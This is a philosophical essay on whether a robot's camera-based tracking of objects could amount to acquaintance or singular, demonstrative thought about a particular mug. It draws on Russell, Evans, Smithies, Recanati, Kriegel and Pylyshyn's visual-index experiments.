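# Whether a machine's perception could make objects available for it to think about

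## The question and the terms it needs

Many philosophers hold that a mind can think about a particular thing, as opposed to a kind of thing, only if that thing is available to it, and that perception is the basic way things become available. For example, a shopper who looks at a pear can wonder whether that pear is ripe. Philosophers disagree about what perception supplies in such a case. Candidates include direct awareness of the thing, attention to it, a causal connection that carries information from it, conscious experience of it, and practical skill in dealing with it. A machine with cameras clearly has some of these and may lack others, so the dispute bears on whether a machine's perception could give it anything to think about.

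### The mug and the blindfold

Smithies (2011), in *What Is the Role of Consciousness in Demonstrative Thought?*, uses an example to distinguish two ways of thinking about an object. Someone standing among white mugs puts on a blindfold, points at random and says "that mug is white". The person is thinking about whichever mug the finger happens to be pointing at, even though the sentence sounds like a remark about one mug in particular. With the blindfold off, the person can look at the mug and think about that very mug.

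The blindfolded person has a descriptive thought, which is about whatever fits a description. A singular thought is about a particular thing itself. In *Reclaiming Russellian Singular Thoughts*, Geirsson illustrates the difference with someone who comes upon a grisly murder and thinks that Smith's murderer is insane. If the thinker knows who did it, the thought is about that person; otherwise it is about whoever murdered Smith. Demonstrative thought is singular thought of the form "that mug". The philosopher Gareth Evans, whose work Smithies starts from, held that it depends on the thinker perceiving the object at the time.

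Smithies follows Evans in rejecting the idea that the sighted person's "that mug" is a disguised description, such as "the mug I am now seeing". Using that description requires the concepts of seeing and of oneself, which a demonstrative thought does not require. The description also fails to single out one mug when several identical ones are in view. Adding a location does not always solve this problem. Evans imagined pills spilt across a table and argued that a perceiver can often pick out the exact place of a pill only as the place where that pill is. In such cases, the description of the place depends on first perceiving the pill.

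But seeing an object does not make every thought about it singular. Hawthorne and Manley (2014), in *Response*, point out that someone looking at a dog, Fido, can still have the general thought that the dog they are currently perceiving is happy. That thought is about Fido only because the thinker is perceiving Fido, and they could have had the same thought if Fido had never existed.

When the blindfold comes off, light from the mug begins to affect what the person believes, and the person can attend to the mug, experience it consciously, and reach for it accurately. Because these changes happen together, the blindfold example also leaves open which of them lets the person think about the mug. "Perceptual availability" is a neutral name for whatever perception has to provide for that to happen. The older word is "acquaintance", which Bertrand Russell used for direct awareness of a thing and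 which later writers have extended to much weaker links.

### Aboutness, original and derived

Descriptive and singular thoughts are both about something. Philosophers call this property intentionality, or intentional directedness, and it is not specially connected with intending to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows one can aim at different targets. A thought can be about something that doesn't exist. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, observe that believing in Santa Claus and believing in Poseidon are different states of mind, although neither figure is real.

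Many things without minds also have intentionality. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, mentions the lines on a map, which are about streets, and the needle of a fuel gauge, which is about the petrol in the tank. Their intentionality is derived, meaning they have it because people make and read them that way. Speaks defines original intentionality as intentionality that cannot be explained in terms of other intentional phenomena.

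Dennett and Haugeland test the contrast on a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A coin of the right weight and size puts the machine into a physical state that its owners treat as meaning "quarter here". If a slug produces the same state, that counts as an error. In Panama, the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as the American quarter. The machine would work the same way there, but the quarter-balboa would be the right coin and the American quarter would be the slug. Only the purposes of the people who build and use the machine determine whether its state is correct.

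Dennett and Haugeland report that many people have been persuaded that any robot, however elaborate, is a drinks machine on a larger scale, but they remark that this thought "is not really an argument". The approach they find most promising is to deny that human mental representations have a special, original intentionality either. If they are right, lacking original intentionality does not distinguish machines from people.

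Smithies also uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two senses of "conscious". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to see white. It is access conscious if the subject can use it spontaneously in reasoning, in speech and in the control of action. Smithies asks whether perception must be phenomenally conscious to support demonstrative thought, and the test case is blindsight, in which patients respond correctly to things they do not consciously see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) cites John Searle, who denies that access is a proper sense of "conscious", and Daniel Dennett, among those who doubt that the phenomenal sense is distinct from the others.

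### A robot in front of two mugs

A robot with cameras and an arm faces two identical white mugs. Its cameras turn the light from the mugs into grids of numbers. A neural network (a program that gets its settings by training on examples) uses these numbers to compute features such as edges, curves, colour and distance. The system marks off two mug-shaped regions and gives each a label, say 17 for the left mug and 18 for the right. When the next images arrive, it matches each region to the earlier one closest in position and movement and carries the label across. If someone slides the left mug along the table, label 17 goes with it. The arm's controller reads the position stored under 17 and steers the gripper there. A language module reads the colour stored under 17 and produces the sentence "that mug is white".

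In outline, this is ordinary engineering. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that work in physical surroundings, describes the same order of processing, in which sensors convert the world into digital data, the system compresses the data, and spatial perception and then reasoning about meaning build on the compressed data.

None of the philosophers above discusses such a robot, but their distinctions apply to it fairly easily. A stored instruction to grasp "the mug nearest the gripper" works like the blindfolded person's description, since it applies to whichever mug fits. The mugs look the same, so no feature in the image separates label 17 from label 18. Label 17 is instead tied to the left mug by that mug's position and the series of images it has caused. The label resembles the mental "tag" or "file" that, as Hawthorne and Manley note, theorists now commonly use to explain singular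 thought. It also comes close to meeting the definition of access consciousness, at least if the robot does anything that deserves to be called reasoning. The steps just described do not settle whether there is anything it is like to be the robot.

Suppose someone covers the cameras and swaps the mugs. When the cover comes off, the robot assigns label 17 to the mug now on the left. Either the label is about the original mug and the robot has made a mistake, or it was always about whatever stands on the left and there is no mistake. The engineers can choose whichever answer suits them, as the owners of the drinks machine do. It is harder to say whether either answer is correct regardless of their choice.

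It helps to keep three questions about the robot apart.

**Are its states about anything in their own right?** Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think the internal states of some language models are about things in their own right, because they stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world. They add that having images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, so the robot's cameras do not settle whether its states are about anything. They leave aside whether such systems understand or think. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the opposite view, arguing that words get their meanings from a speaker's intentions and other attitudes, and that language models lack the right kind. Part of its argument is that the models learn from text alone, which would not be true of a robot with cameras, but the point about intentions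 might still apply.

**Are they about this mug?** A state could be about mugs in general, or about whiteness, without being about the mug on the left. The robot's sentence and its internal states may also differ in whether they are about that mug. According to *Singular Reference Without Singular Thought*, referring to a particular thing is easy, while thinking of it singularly takes perception or memory. If so, the robot's words "that mug" could refer to the left mug even if nothing inside the robot amounted to a thought about it.

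**Is the mug present to the robot?** A person can think about a particular mug left at home, even though it isn't present to them. Smithies says that human perceptual experience has the character of confronting us with objects, and that blindsight patients lack this experience. Other philosophers explain presence by what a perceiver can do. On either account, answering yes to the second question doesn't settle this one.

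### The argument against the robot

A sceptic about machine perception can argue as follows.

1. Original directedness at a particular thing requires that the thing be available to the thinker.
2. Availability requires condition X.
3. A machine whose inputs are only causally and functionally connected to the world lacks X.

So such a machine has no original directedness at any particular thing.

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, examines a similar argument: genuine thought requires sensory capacities, language models have none, so language models do not genuinely think. One could reply, Chalmers notes, that text input is a kind of sense, that thought does not need senses, or that the conclusion holds for text-only models but not for systems that process images and sound and control a body. The last reply could apply to the robot with the mugs. The argument from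 availability is harder to answer in the robot's case, because it requires something more than the cameras the robot already has.

Chalmers notes that "sensing" can mean taking in input from outside, having rich sensory experience, or using picture-like representations, and that a system can do one of these without another. The meaning of "availability" varies at least as much.

| What availability is | Condition X | What premise 3 then asserts about the robot |
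|---|---|---|
| Direct awareness | Awareness of the mug that rests on no inference or description | Its processing is a kind of inference, or is no awareness at all |
| An attentional link | Singling the mug out and keeping hold of it as it moves | Label 17 does not single out the mug in the required way |
| A causal connection with the right function | States whose own function is to carry information about the mug | Its functions are only those its designers and users give it |
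| Conscious experience | Phenomenal consciousness of the mug | There is nothing it is like for the robot to register the mug |
| A relation with the object as a part | Experience that has the mug itself as a part | It has only internal states that the mug causes |
| Skilled access | Practical mastery of how the mug's appearance changes with movement | It moves its cameras and arm without such mastery |

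Premise 3 is stronger in some rows than in others. Where X is an attentional link or a causal connection, the condition is itself largely causal and functional, so the sceptic has to show that the robot has the wrong causal and functional connections to the world, not just that it has no other kind. Where X is conscious experience, the premise depends almost entirely on whether such connections can be enough for consciousness. Someone who thinks that consciousness is a further fact, beyond how a system is organised, may accept the premise, but a functionalist, who thinks that the right organisation is all there is to consciousness, will reject it. Evans leaned towards the functionalist view, since on Smithies's reading he held that perceptual information is conscious when it feeds a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons.

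The sceptic's argument also risks shifting from perceptual contact to consciousness partway through. The blindfold example makes premise 1 attractive, but it supports only a need for some perceptual contact. If X is phenomenal consciousness, the thought that robots feel nothing makes premise 3 attractive too. A sceptic who relies on both the example and this thought needs an independent argument for premise 2, to get from contact to consciousness. Smithies offers one for human thinkers, arguing that only conscious perception justifies beliefs about an object without support from other beliefs, and that a demonstrative concept of the object requires such justification.

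### Doing without availability

Some philosophers would reject premise 1. Geirsson takes from Sarah Sawyer three conditions that guide theories of singular thought: the thinker thinks of the object directly rather than by description, the object exists, and the thinker is acquainted with it. Semantic instrumentalists keep only the first, and hold that coining a name for whatever fits a description is enough. Robin Jeshion also drops the other two, and allows singular thoughts about Vulcan, a nonexistent planet posited by the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. Jeshion instead requires a mental file, which a thinker opens only for things that matter to the thinker's plans or feelings. Sawyer replies that a thought can have singular form and still fail, which preserves the acquaintance requirement for thoughts that succeed. The robot could produce a parallel case if a reflection on the table received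 its own label.

Others keep the requirement but make it easy to meet. On one common view, a teacher who reads an unknown student's name on a class list can have a singular thought about that student, because a chain of speakers connects the name to the student. Geirsson thinks this standard is far too weak and requires both acquaintance and conscious attention. A review of *New Essays on Singular Thought* points out that "acquaintance" is a term of art, so defenders of the requirement can weaken it, and that even the weakened version rules out instrumentalism.

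Hawthorne and Manley reject the requirement outright. Abbott's review of their 2012 book, *The Reference Book*, quotes their "liberalism" as the view that "there is no general acquaintance restriction on reference or singular thought". They answer an argument that stipulating a name would otherwise give us knowledge too easily. If Le Verrier had stipulated that "Neptune" was to name the planet disturbing the orbit of Uranus, he could apparently have known, of that very planet and without looking through a telescope, that it was the disturber if any single planet was. This seems too easy, and the explanation may be that he lacked acquaintance with the planet. Hawthorne and Manley reply that the knowledge would seem just as much too easy if Le Verrier's arm could magically stretch into space and he named the planet by touch. He would then have a causal link to the planet, so the lack of one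 was not the problem. In their *Response* they add that nobody has perceived tomorrow, yet thoughts about tomorrow seem no different in kind from thoughts about yesterday.

These are good reasons to doubt that every singular thought needs a perceptual or causal link to its object. Chalmers gives another reason for caution about premise 1 by arguing that a being that has never had senses could still judge that one plus one is two. If he is right, the premise should cover concrete things like mugs but not numbers.

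But liberalism gives only limited support to the idea that a robot could think about objects. Hawthorne and Manley set aside the question of what makes anything represent anything, so their view doesn't show that any machine has original intentionality. Even if liberalism is true, thoughts like a sighted person's "that mug" still depend on seeing the object, though Smithies allows that other demonstrative thoughts rest on memory or testimony. A liberal could allow that a robot whose states already have original intentionality might think about the left mug under a name coined for it, but would still have to explain what it takes for the robot to think "that mug" when the mug is in front of its cameras.

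## Russell's acquaintance: direct awareness without description

Most accounts of what perception gives a thinker start from Bertrand Russell's, even when they disagree with it. Raleigh, in *The Recent Renaissance Of Acquaintance*, notes that the Cambridge philosopher John Grote wrote of "knowledge of acquaintance" as early as 1865. But Russell defined the word so strictly that nobody is acquainted with ordinary physical objects, such as a mug.

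### Acquaintance and description

In *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description* (1911), Russell says that a person is acquainted with an object when they have "a direct cognitive relation to that object", which means being aware of the object itself. A chapter with the same title in his book *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) adds that this awareness involves no inference and no knowledge of truths. Russell's example is the brown of a table. Someone looking at the table can learn many truths about the colour, such as that it is rather dark, but none of them makes the person know the colour itself any better.

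We know a thing by description when we know that exactly one thing fits the description. Before an election, people know that the candidate with the most votes will win. They may have met that candidate, but they don't yet know which one it is.

Russell's principle is that every proposition we can understand must be "composed wholly of constituents with which we are acquainted". He reasons that nobody can judge or suppose something without knowing what the judgement or supposition is about. The principle rests on a theory of judgement. When someone judges that A loves B, the judgement is a relation that joins that person to A, love and B, and the person must be acquainted with all three.

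Russell's principle of acquaintance allows thought about absent things but makes nearly all of it descriptive. Julius Caesar, for example, is not a constituent of our thoughts about him. According to Russell, to judge that Caesar conquered Gaul is to judge that exactly one man had the name "Julius Caesar" and that he conquered Gaul. The thinker can make this judgment because they are acquainted with the sound or shape of the name and with the general ideas involved.

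Russell also rejects the view that an inner "idea" of Caesar can stand in for the man. He argues that such ideas would come between us and things, and that linking an idea to its object would require another idea, and so on without end. He concludes that acquaintance is purely a relation and needs no inner copy of its object. On this view, a robot would not become acquainted with a mug just by storing a label for it.

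Russell's texts count against summaries that describe acquaintance as a direct causal interaction with an object. In the 1912 chapter, he says that we are not acquainted with the table and so know it by a causal description, as "the physical object which causes such-and-such sense-data". He also thought we are acquainted with universals such as whiteness, which don't act on anyone's eyes. The causal reading fits his successors better. Sawyer (2012), in *Cognitivism*, reports that acquaintance theorists now agree that acquaintance with a concrete object requires a causal relation to it.

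### The test by doubt

Russell used doubt to decide what we are acquainted with. A person looking at a table can doubt, without absurdity, whether there is a table at all, but cannot doubt the colour, shape and hardness that make up its appearance, which Russell called sense-data. He concluded that we are acquainted with sense-data but not with physical objects such as tables and mugs, or with other people's minds. On this view, even Bismarck's friends were acquainted only with sense-data that they connected with his body. Russell thought we are also acquainted with remembered sense-data, our own thoughts and feelings, universals and perhaps the self.

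Recanati (2009), in *Singular Thought*, gives a second reason why Russell restricted what we can be acquainted with. In a letter to the logician Gottlob Frege, Russell had insisted that Mont Blanc itself is part of what we believe when we believe that it is 4,000 metres high. Suppose a hiker believes this, then sees Mont Blanc without recognising it and thinks "that mountain is lower than 4,000 metres". If both beliefs contain the mountain, the hiker believes and disbelieves the same proposition without being irrational. Russell avoided this result by denying that either belief contains the mountain. Objects of acquaintance then had to be things that cannot be misidentified in this way, and sense-data were the obvious candidates.

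Neither argument shows that we cannot be directly aware of a mug. The argument from doubt works only if being directly aware of the mug rules out doubting that it exists. Kriegel, in *What Is Knowledge by Acquaintance?*, calls this claim infallibilism and traces it to Russell's view that acquaintance is a basic relation, which cannot hold unless its object exists. But a relation can require its object to exist without guaranteeing that anyone can tell the relation holds. For example, a person can stand next to a mug only if there is a mug, but in a dark kitchen they can do so while doubting that it is there. In the hiker's case, Recanati follows Frege in allowing that one mountain can be presented to the mind in two ways. The hiker fails to connect the two, but may still be directly aware of the mountain while looking at it.

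### Two definitions, and the robot

Russell ran together two definitions of knowledge by acquaintance, which Kriegel separates.

On the non-propositional definition, a person knows a thing by acquaintance if they know it and that knowledge doesn't logically depend on knowing any truth about it. Kriegel imagines a next-door neighbour who happens to be the mayor. Someone unaware that she is the mayor doesn't know her *as* the mayor but still knows her. The definition allows that, in practice, people may always know some truth about whatever they know by acquaintance.

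On the awareness definition, a person knows a thing by acquaintance if they are aware of it without relying on awareness of something else or applying a concept to it. In Kriegel's example, we hear a fridge by hearing its noise and classifying the noise as a fridge's. We don't need to do this to hear the noise itself, so we are acquainted with the noise but not with the fridge.

Kriegel does not discuss machines, but both definitions can be applied to the robot with two white mugs. Suppose its engineers delete the colour and category stored under label 17. The tracker still follows the left mug by position and movement, and the arm can still reach it. The robot's ability to track and reach the mug therefore doesn't depend on those records, though a critic could say that a stored position is itself a truth about the mug. Even if the robot meets this part of the non-propositional definition,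 it must also *know* the mug, and the definition doesn't explain what knowing is. Knowing no truths about a thing isn't enough for acquaintance, since a doorbell knows no truths about visitors and nobody concludes that it is acquainted with them.

The robot reaches the mug only through grids of numbers, which would make its contact indirect on the awareness definition if it were aware of those numbers. A person's judgement about a mug also depends on cells in the retina, of which the person is unaware. Raleigh assumes that philosophers who call acquaintance simple don't mean to deny that it rests on physical processes of this kind. If all such processing counted as inference, people would fail to meet the definition too. Whether the robot meets the condition about concepts depends on its design. A system that finds a region only by first classifying it as a mug fails, while one that marks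 off the region first and classifies it later may pass.

Kriegel observes that Russell never explains what awareness consists in, and suspects that Russell thought it could not be analysed. Neither a sceptic who says the robot lacks awareness nor an engineer who says it is aware can therefore derive their claim from Russell's definition.

In *Knowledge of things*, Duncan (2018) argues that a diner who looks round a restaurant knows its eight tables just by being aware of them, even without believing that there are eight. Duncan thinks awareness is unanalysable, but allows that others may reduce it to a tracking relation, which means being in a state that varies causally with the thing and is ready for use in thought. The robot's record of the left mug nearly fits that description. Duncan adds that the state must represent the thing as it is, and finds it natural to require something like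 justification as well. It is harder to say what justification would be for a region in an image.

### If only inner items qualify

If Russell's restriction stands, someone who looks at a mug and thinks "that mug is white" is thinking of whatever causes certain white, curved sense-data. So if premise 1 is true and availability is acquaintance in Russell's sense, no person has original directedness at any mug either. The sceptic's argument then proves too much, because it applies to people as well as robots.

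The sceptic can fall back on a weaker claim, that people at least *describe* mugs by starting from something they are acquainted with. Unlike "the mug I am now seeing", Russell's descriptions can distinguish identical mugs because they can contain a name for a particular sense-datum. The left mug is the cause of *this* and the right mug is the cause of *that*. In a footnote to the paper's reprint in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays* (1917), Russell keeps "this" as the only strict name for a particular. These descriptions need tightening, since the lamp is also a cause of the sense-datum. A small child can also presumably think about a mug without thinking about causes.

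If any of the robot's internal states could serve as its sense-data, the best candidate is the patch of image data that the mug produces. The patch can be physical and still qualify. As Raleigh stresses, Russell's sense-data are distinct from anyone's awareness of them, and by 1921 Russell identified them with the basic constituents of the physical world. The robot also doesn't need to be aware of its own awareness, because Russell supposed that animals are acquainted with sense-data without noticing that they are.

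It is harder to say who would be acquainted with the patch. Russell preferred the word "acquaintance" to "presentation" because it emphasises the need for a subject. An engineer who views the image on a monitor is a subject, but the engineer is acquainted with sense-data from the monitor, and this doesn't make the robot acquainted with the patch. Inside the robot, the arm's controller reads the patch's position. If reading were enough, any component that takes in a number from another would be a subject. If the controller instead needed an inner picture of the patch, we would have to ask how it is acquainted with the picture, which is the regress Russell raised as an objection to ideas. The remaining candidate is the robot as a whole, but that requires explaining what makes it aware of the patch rather than merely changed by it.

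Calling image data "sense-data" gives the robot something to be acquainted with, but it doesn't make the robot acquainted with it. Nor does it provide the certainty Russell required. A stored number is certain only in the thin sense that it cannot differ from itself, which is equally true of the number of pebbles in a jar. Russell wanted *knowledge* that leaves no room for doubt, and a program can misread a value.

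### If mugs qualify

Few philosophers now accept the whole of Russell's picture. Raleigh lists five of his commitments:

- we are never acquainted with ordinary physical things
- all knowledge rests on acquaintance
- we understand only propositions whose constituents we are acquainted with
- acquaintance with a present sense-datum reveals it completely
- being acquainted with something is already a way of knowing it.

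On Raleigh's reading, most recent authors would reject at least one of these, and quite possibly all five. But if mugs can be objects of acquaintance, something other than freedom from doubt must distinguish direct contact from description.

Recanati treats acquaintance as a channel of information. Someone who sees Mont Blanc can open a mental file on it, where they store what they learn through that contact. The file is about whatever the information comes from, even if much of the information is wrong. The robot's label works in much the same way. If a badly adjusted camera causes "blue" to appear under label 17, it is natural to say that the robot is wrong about the left mug's colour, because the data came from that mug. If such a channel is enough, the robot is a good candidate for acquaintance with mugs.

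Kriegel replaces certainty with accuracy and a kind of experience. On this account, someone is aware of a thing when they have an accurate mental representation of it with "presence phenomenology", the feel of the thing's being there in the flesh, which is missing when we merely think about it or imagine it. The representation must be accurate, but an indistinguishable one could have been inaccurate. A chance match is not enough for accuracy. Kriegel imagines someone who hallucinates a strawberry a yard from their nose while another person puts an identical real strawberry on that spot. The hallucinator is still not aware of the real one. Similarly, if a software fault made the robot register a phantom mug and someone happened to put a mug there, the match would not make the robot aware of the real mug.

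Recanati's channel and Kriegel's conditions lead to the same conclusion about the phantom mug but may lead to different conclusions about a robot that is working properly. If there is nothing it is like to be the robot, it has no presence phenomenology, so on Kriegel's account it would not be aware of any mugs, however well it tracked them.

Siegel, in *The uneasy heirs of acquaintance*, discusses philosophers such as Gareth Evans, John McDowell and Bill Brewer, who apply Russell's relation to external objects. Brewer, for example, holds that perceiving a mug itself gives the experience its character. On this approach, a single relation anchors thoughts about the mug, gives the experience its character, and puts the perceiver in a position to know things about the mug. Siegel thinks the picture is "oversold", because a relation can play one of these roles without playing the others.

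If they can, the sceptic has more to prove, since the robot's lack of experience would not by itself show that it cannot anchor thoughts to a mug. That inference goes beyond Siegel, who holds that we see an object in the way that supports "that" thoughts only if our visual experience sets it apart from its immediate surroundings. An iguana that blends into a shrub fails this condition even when its surface is in plain view.

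### Whether singular thought needs acquaintance at all

The philosopher David Kaplan introduced the name "Newman 1" for whoever will be the first person born in the twenty-second century. Nobody alive has perceived this person or any effect of theirs, but semantic instrumentalists hold that we can have singular thoughts about Newman 1 just by using the name. As Recanati explains, Kaplan's wider point was that language extends what we can think. Names passed down from speaker to speaker do this. Kaplan saw no reason why a name introduced by description couldn't do the same, and if he was right, premise 1 is false.

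Evans resisted this with the name "Julius", which he introduced for whoever invented the zip. Someone who accepts "Julius was clever" has the same evidence and expectations as someone who accepts "the inventor of the zip was clever", so on Evans's view the name brings no new belief. Recanati objects that this assumes the point in dispute. Evans's comparison is still useful for asking whether a label that a robot assigns in advance to the next mug to arrive adds anything to that description. Before the mug arrives, the label adds nothing. Once the tracker is following the mug, the label stays with it, even when a different mug is the next to arrive.

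Hawthorne and Manley reject any acquaintance requirement, partly on the basis of how we report beliefs. They propose that a report such as "John believes that you are tall" is true only if John has a singular thought about you. Since we make such reports freely, singular thought must be common even without acquaintance. Recanati answers that John may believe every six-year-old can learn tennis in ten lessons without ever having heard of Ann, who is six. Someone can still tell Ann, truly in a sense, "John believes that you can learn tennis in ten lessons". Hawthorne and Manley's principle then implies that John has a singular thought about Ann. Recanati recalls that Hawthorne accepted this conclusion in a seminar in 2008.

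This looks like a good reason to reject the principle. The principle would also make it far too easy for machines to have singular thoughts. A robot with the general rule "white mugs are safe to lift" would have a singular thought about a mug in another city if someone could truly say, in the same loose sense, "the robot thinks your mug is safe to lift".

Premise 1 might also hold in a narrower form. Raleigh describes Jessica Pepp's distinction between thoughts that have an object in their content and thoughts that are about an object other than by fitting it. Even if the first kind doesn't require acquaintance, the second might. The sceptic could restrict premise 1 to the second kind and still apply it to "that mug".

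Sawyer keeps the acquaintance requirement by widening acquaintance to include contact through traces. A runner who sees large footprints in the sand and says "He has big feet" can have a singular thought about whoever left them. The trace must come from a real object, and someone must perceive the trace. So astronomers can be acquainted with a planet through an orbit's wobble, but nobody was ever acquainted with Vulcan, which didn't exist.

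On this view, premise 1 is true of successful singular thoughts, but objects become available easily. A ring of coffee on the table would make the missing mug available to anyone who sees the ring. Sawyer still classes thoughts about Julius, the inventor of the zip, as descriptive, although a zip seems to be a trace of its inventor much as a footprint is a trace of a runner. It is not obvious which traces make an object available and which do not.

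Recanati's own solution is to treat acquaintance as a norm. The function of a mental file is to store information gained through contact with its object. A thinker who expects such contact can open a file early, as Le Verrier could for Neptune before anyone had found it. If the contact follows, Recanati sees no reason to deny that the earlier thoughts were singular. Premise 1 would then have to require that a thinker have states whose function is to store what such contact provides, even if the thinker is not in contact with the object at the time of the thought. Pointing out that a particular mug is out of the robot's sight would no longer help the sceptic, who would have to show that labels such as 17 have this function only because engineers gave it to them, and that a function acquired that way doesn't count.

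## Picking out one object by attention and tracking

On Recanati's account, someone who opens a mental file on a mountain needs a channel that carries information from it. Gareth Evans likewise held that thoughts like "that mug" need such a channel, but he argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that the perceiver must also know which thing the thought is about.

### Why a causal link is not enough

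Evans called this requirement Russell's Principle. *Understanding Evans* (Grush, 2018) explains that a thinker meets it if they can distinguish the object from everything else. They might do this by perceiving the object and finding out where it is, by recognising it when they come across it, or by knowing something true of it alone.

The opposing view, which Evans called the photograph model, holds that a thought is about whatever caused it in the right way, whether or not the thinker can tell that thing apart from others. In the same way, a photograph of one of two identical twins is of the twin who stood in front of the camera, even if nobody can tell which twin that was.

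Evans thought people find this model attractive partly because they confuse words with thoughts. In Grush's example, someone repeats a name from a sentence in a language they don't understand. The name still refers to its bearer because of how it reached the speaker, but it doesn't follow that the speaker has any belief about the bearer. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues against Evans that a person can think about someone through a name without knowing anything that singles them out. Grush replies that Burge is also drawing a conclusion about thoughts from a fact about names. This reply shows that Burge needs a separate argument about thought, but not that Russell's Principle is true.

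Evans also tried to explain why we so readily assume that people are thinking about the source of their information. In his example, a visitor to an office says "I'd like to register a complaint", and the receptionist answers "Then you want to see Mr X". The visitor may never have heard of Mr X and may have expected to fill in a form. But the receptionist knows what the visitor is trying to do and who can help, and describes the visitor's desire accordingly. Similarly, we assume that thinkers mean to think about whatever their information came from, so we credit them with thoughts about it. People who know what a robot's tracker is for could easily make the same assumption about the robot.

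### What the perceiver must be able to do

Evans started from an information link, a causal pathway along which a perceiver receives information about an object. His example was a photograph of a red ball on a yellow cube. The picture's content is general, since "something red and round is on something yellow and square" would be just as true of any similar arrangement. But the photograph is of one particular ball and cube, because we would have to look at those objects to find out whether the camera was working properly. Similarly, the robot's record of a white, curved region would fit either mug. But by Evans's test, the record under label 17 is of the left mug, because an engineer checking the camera would compare the record with that mug.

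On Evans's account, the perceiver must also be disposed to treat information that comes through the link as relevant to whether their thoughts about the object are true. This disposition must be unmediated, meaning that it doesn't rely on other beliefs. For example, someone who sees a mug tip over comes to believe that it is tipping without first concluding that something is causing an image of tipping, and then that this something is the mug. Smithies thinks this condition is necessary but doubts two others that Evans imposed, that the perceiver can locate the object and that they can keep track of it as it moves.

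Evans required the perceiver to locate the object because material things differ from one another in where they are. Perception gives the object's position in egocentric space, which is centred on the perceiver's body, and the perceiver uses that position to look or reach. They can then place the object in objective space, the space of kilometres and compass directions, if they know how the two spaces are related.

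The perceiver need not know the object's exact position. Someone who hears a beetle eating inside a wooden beam can home in on it before they can say where it is. Someone wearing prisms that shift everything to one side sees objects in the wrong places, but can still find an object by watching it and moving towards it. By contrast, a person watching a footballer on television cannot use the picture to find the player. Evans held that the viewer therefore thinks of the player partly by description, as the person causing these images.

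The philosopher John Campbell objects with a case of two identical tomatoes and a mirror. One tomato is behind the angled mirror, exactly where the other's reflection appears to be. A viewer who doesn't suspect the mirror says "that tomato" and seems to be thinking about the reflected one, despite being wrong about where it is. Grush answers that the viewer could discover the mirror by moving around, and that Evans can count this as an ability to locate the reflected tomato. The same answer weakens Smithies's complaint that people can think about things whose location they misperceive. To refute the location condition, a critic needs a case in which the perceiver *couldn't* find the object but still has a demonstrative thought about it.

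Evans's own example of the spilt pills, in which the perceiver has to pick out a pill before they can pick out its exact place, points to a more serious problem with the location condition. Lerman (2004), in *Vision-Based Demonstratives*, argues that the only defensible version of the condition assumes that the perceiver can already distinguish the object, so being able to locate an object can't explain being able to distinguish it.

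Lerman's alternative relies on attention. The visual system delivers information about a pill's colour, shape and position already grouped as information about one thing. The perceiver attends to that thing and grasps that they are doing so. Information about the pill's location still matters because it helps the perceiver grasp that they are attending to the pill.

Evans's last condition, the generality constraint, applies to thought in general. It requires that someone who can think that the mug is white and that the pill is round also be able to think that the mug is round. Grush uses the phrase "has mass" to show how much this demands. A person might learn the phrase by lifting heavy objects, but they don't understand it until they can also grasp the thought that electrons have mass. Smithies suspects that even chimpanzees cannot recombine their concepts this freely.

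### Holding on to a thing without describing it

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a mechanism that could pick out an object, such as one of the pills, without using a description of it. *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* (Pylyshyn, 2001) begins with the problem of adding new information to what a person has already seen. Suppose someone looking at a drawing notices that one of its corners is a right angle. To store this fact, their visual system has to connect it to the existing record of that corner. A description may not identify the right record, because several corners may fit it or the corner may have changed. We can label the corners in a diagram to tell them apart, but most things in the world don't have labels.

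Pylyshyn's solution is that the visual system itself supplies something like labels, which he calls visual indexes or FINSTs (short for "fingers of instantiation"). Early visual processing groups features into clusters that usually correspond to separate objects. When a cluster becomes active, for example because something has just appeared, it competes for one of four or five indexes. An index stays with its object as the object moves and changes, so later processes can check the object's colour, shift attention to it or point at it. Pylyshyn compares an index to a pointer in a computer, which gives a program access to an item without describing it.

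An object's properties still affect whether it gets an index. For example, it may get one because it appeared suddenly. But Pylyshyn claims that the visual system doesn't use a record of this property to find the object again.

In support, Pylyshyn describes a search experiment he did with Jacquelyn Burkell. Eleven crosses appeared on a screen, and three to five more appeared a second later. All the crosses then turned into coloured, slanted lines, and people looked for a particular line among the later ones. They searched as if the earlier lines weren't there, and spreading the later lines further apart didn't slow them down. This would be expected if people could go straight to each indexed item without scanning the space between them. Other researchers got similar results but explained them by saying that people suppress the earlier items. Pylyshyn accepts that indexes could work partly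 that way.

Pylyshyn calls the link between an index and its object purely causal. An index doesn't classify its object as anything, so it cannot misclassify it. If an index picks out a shadow, there is no mistake until the system classifies the shadow as a mug. An index is therefore a good candidate for what connects a thought to one particular thing, but it probably lacks original intentionality by itself, since a state that is about something can normally be wrong about it.

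### Experiments on tracking identical objects

In *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) tested whether people can keep track of several things that look exactly alike. Seven students watched ten white crosses while keeping their eyes on a square in the middle of the screen. One to five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. All ten then moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds. The students had to press a key when a target briefly turned into a solid square and ignore the same change in any other cross. With five targets, they responded correctly 85.6% of the time. They became slower and less accurate as the number of targets rose.

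The students could have done this by switching attention quickly from one target to the next. They would store each target's position, return to it, assume the nearest cross was the target, and store its new position. A second experiment made this strategy unreliable. Eleven people tracked four targets among eight fast-moving objects, which stayed so close together that the nearest one would often be the wrong one. They still identified 87% of the changes to targets correctly. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that switching would succeed less than 20% of the time, even if attention moved at the fastest published estimate of its speed, and no more than about 40% of the time on the most favourable assumptions.

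The experiments suggest that people can follow several identical things at once by their continuous histories, but they don't prove that people do this without encoding positions. Pylyshyn concedes that the visual system might record all the targets' positions in parallel, or that attention might have several separate "beams".

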